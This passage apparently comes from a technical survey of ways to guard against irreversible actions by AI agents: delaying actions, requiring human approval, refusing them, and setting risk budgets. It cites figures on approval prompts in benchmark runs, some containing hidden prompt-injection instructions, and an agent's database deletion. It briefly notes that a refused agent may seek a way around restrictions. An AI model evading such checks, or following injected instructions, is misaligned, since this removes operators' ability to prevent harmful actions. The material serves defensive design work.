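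The experiments also revealed a mistake in the classes. Git's usual command for undoing a commit worked in ordinary cases but lost information when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, so committing is R1 only in some situations. The results of undoing a closed browser tab varied even more. Reopening the tab restored an unsaved draft in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and drafts in a rich-text editor were lost in all three.

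### Delay, approval and refusal

If an action cannot be undone, the operator can only intervene before it happens.

| Policy | What happens to the $40 charge | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The harness holds the request and sends it later unless somebody cancels | Waiting, for the agent and everyone who depends on the result |
| Human approval | The harness asks a person and sends the request if they agree | The person's time and attention |
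| Refusal | The harness never sends the request | The agent cannot finish the task itself |

**Delay** addresses the output commit problem by holding each message until nobody will restore the sender to a point before it. *Understanding Soft Errors in Uncore Components* (2015), a study of hardware faults, gives two conditions for keeping this wait short: the system must detect errors quickly and not go back far when it recovers. An operator who may still restore last week's snapshot would have to hold every message for a week.

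A delay meant to catch bad decisions has to be long enough for somebody to notice them. Suppose people discover an agent's errors after two hours on average, with exponentially distributed times. Holding each action for one hour would then catch 1 − e^(−1/2) ≈ 39% of the errors, and holding it for four hours would catch 86%. If three actions each need the result of the one before, a four-hour hold adds 12 hours to the task. Moving the irreversible step to the end avoids much of this delay. In the $40 example, the agent could have tested its script on invented figures before charging anybody.

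The evidence for delaying actions comes mostly from outside agent research. The founder of PocketOS noticed the deletion soon enough that a delay would have saved the database. Guo and colleagues describe Cordon, a system that holds an agent's actions until a whole group of them is ready, but they report no figures for how much it slows the work. They note that Cordon cannot undo an action after releasing it.

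The best measurements are for human approval. Waghmare and Sufi counted how often their program would have stopped to ask for approval in 2,158 recorded runs from two existing tests of AI agents. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked 1,904 times, or about once in every five tool calls. At 30 seconds per question, answering them would take about 16 hours. Of the 770 runs without an attack that had succeeded, 85% would have stopped at least once.

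The other runs contained hidden instructions from an attacker. In 29 of them, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action, and the program would have asked about all 29. A simpler rule, which asks about every change but not about reading, would have caught 18 while asking almost the same number of questions. The program would have caught the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a way to send data out. A rule limited to severe actions would have asked only 1,087 times but caught just 9. These figures don't measure whether people would answer correctly, and NVIDIA's warning about people who approve without reading applies here too.

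Approving actions in a batch reduces the number of questions. A colleague at the shop could check one list of 12 customers and amounts instead of answering 12 requests. The approval has to name those customers and amounts, and the server has to record its use, or a restored agent could use it for someone else.

An operator can also approve a risk budget in advance. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, works out the mathematics. Before each action, the harness makes a cautious estimate of the extra risk and subtracts it from the remaining budget. If too little remains, the harness blocks the action, asks a person or takes a safer action. Chen proves that the total risk stays within the original budget as long as the estimates are never too low, but reports no experiments. The remaining budget has to be stored outside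 the snapshot, because otherwise every restore would refill it.

**Refusal** needs no waiting or reviewer and cannot fail through inattention, but it leaves some of the agent's work undone. PLANARIAN refuses whatever it cannot reverse, but Guo and colleagues did not measure how much useful work this prevents. As a rough indication, Waghmare and Sufi put 115 (57%) of the 203 tools on their list that have any outside effect in R4, so a strict ban on R4 tools would remove more than half of them. This percentage does not account for how often agents use each tool, and the classes are still drafts.

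In Chen's design, the harness replaces a risky action with a safer one. It saves an email as a draft instead of sending it, or prepares a payment for somebody to approve. The operator must fix these substitutes in advance, so that nobody can choose a convenient one afterwards. The agent can still finish most of its work, but a person has to send the draft. A plain refusal, like a strict network rule, may lead the agent to look for a way around it.
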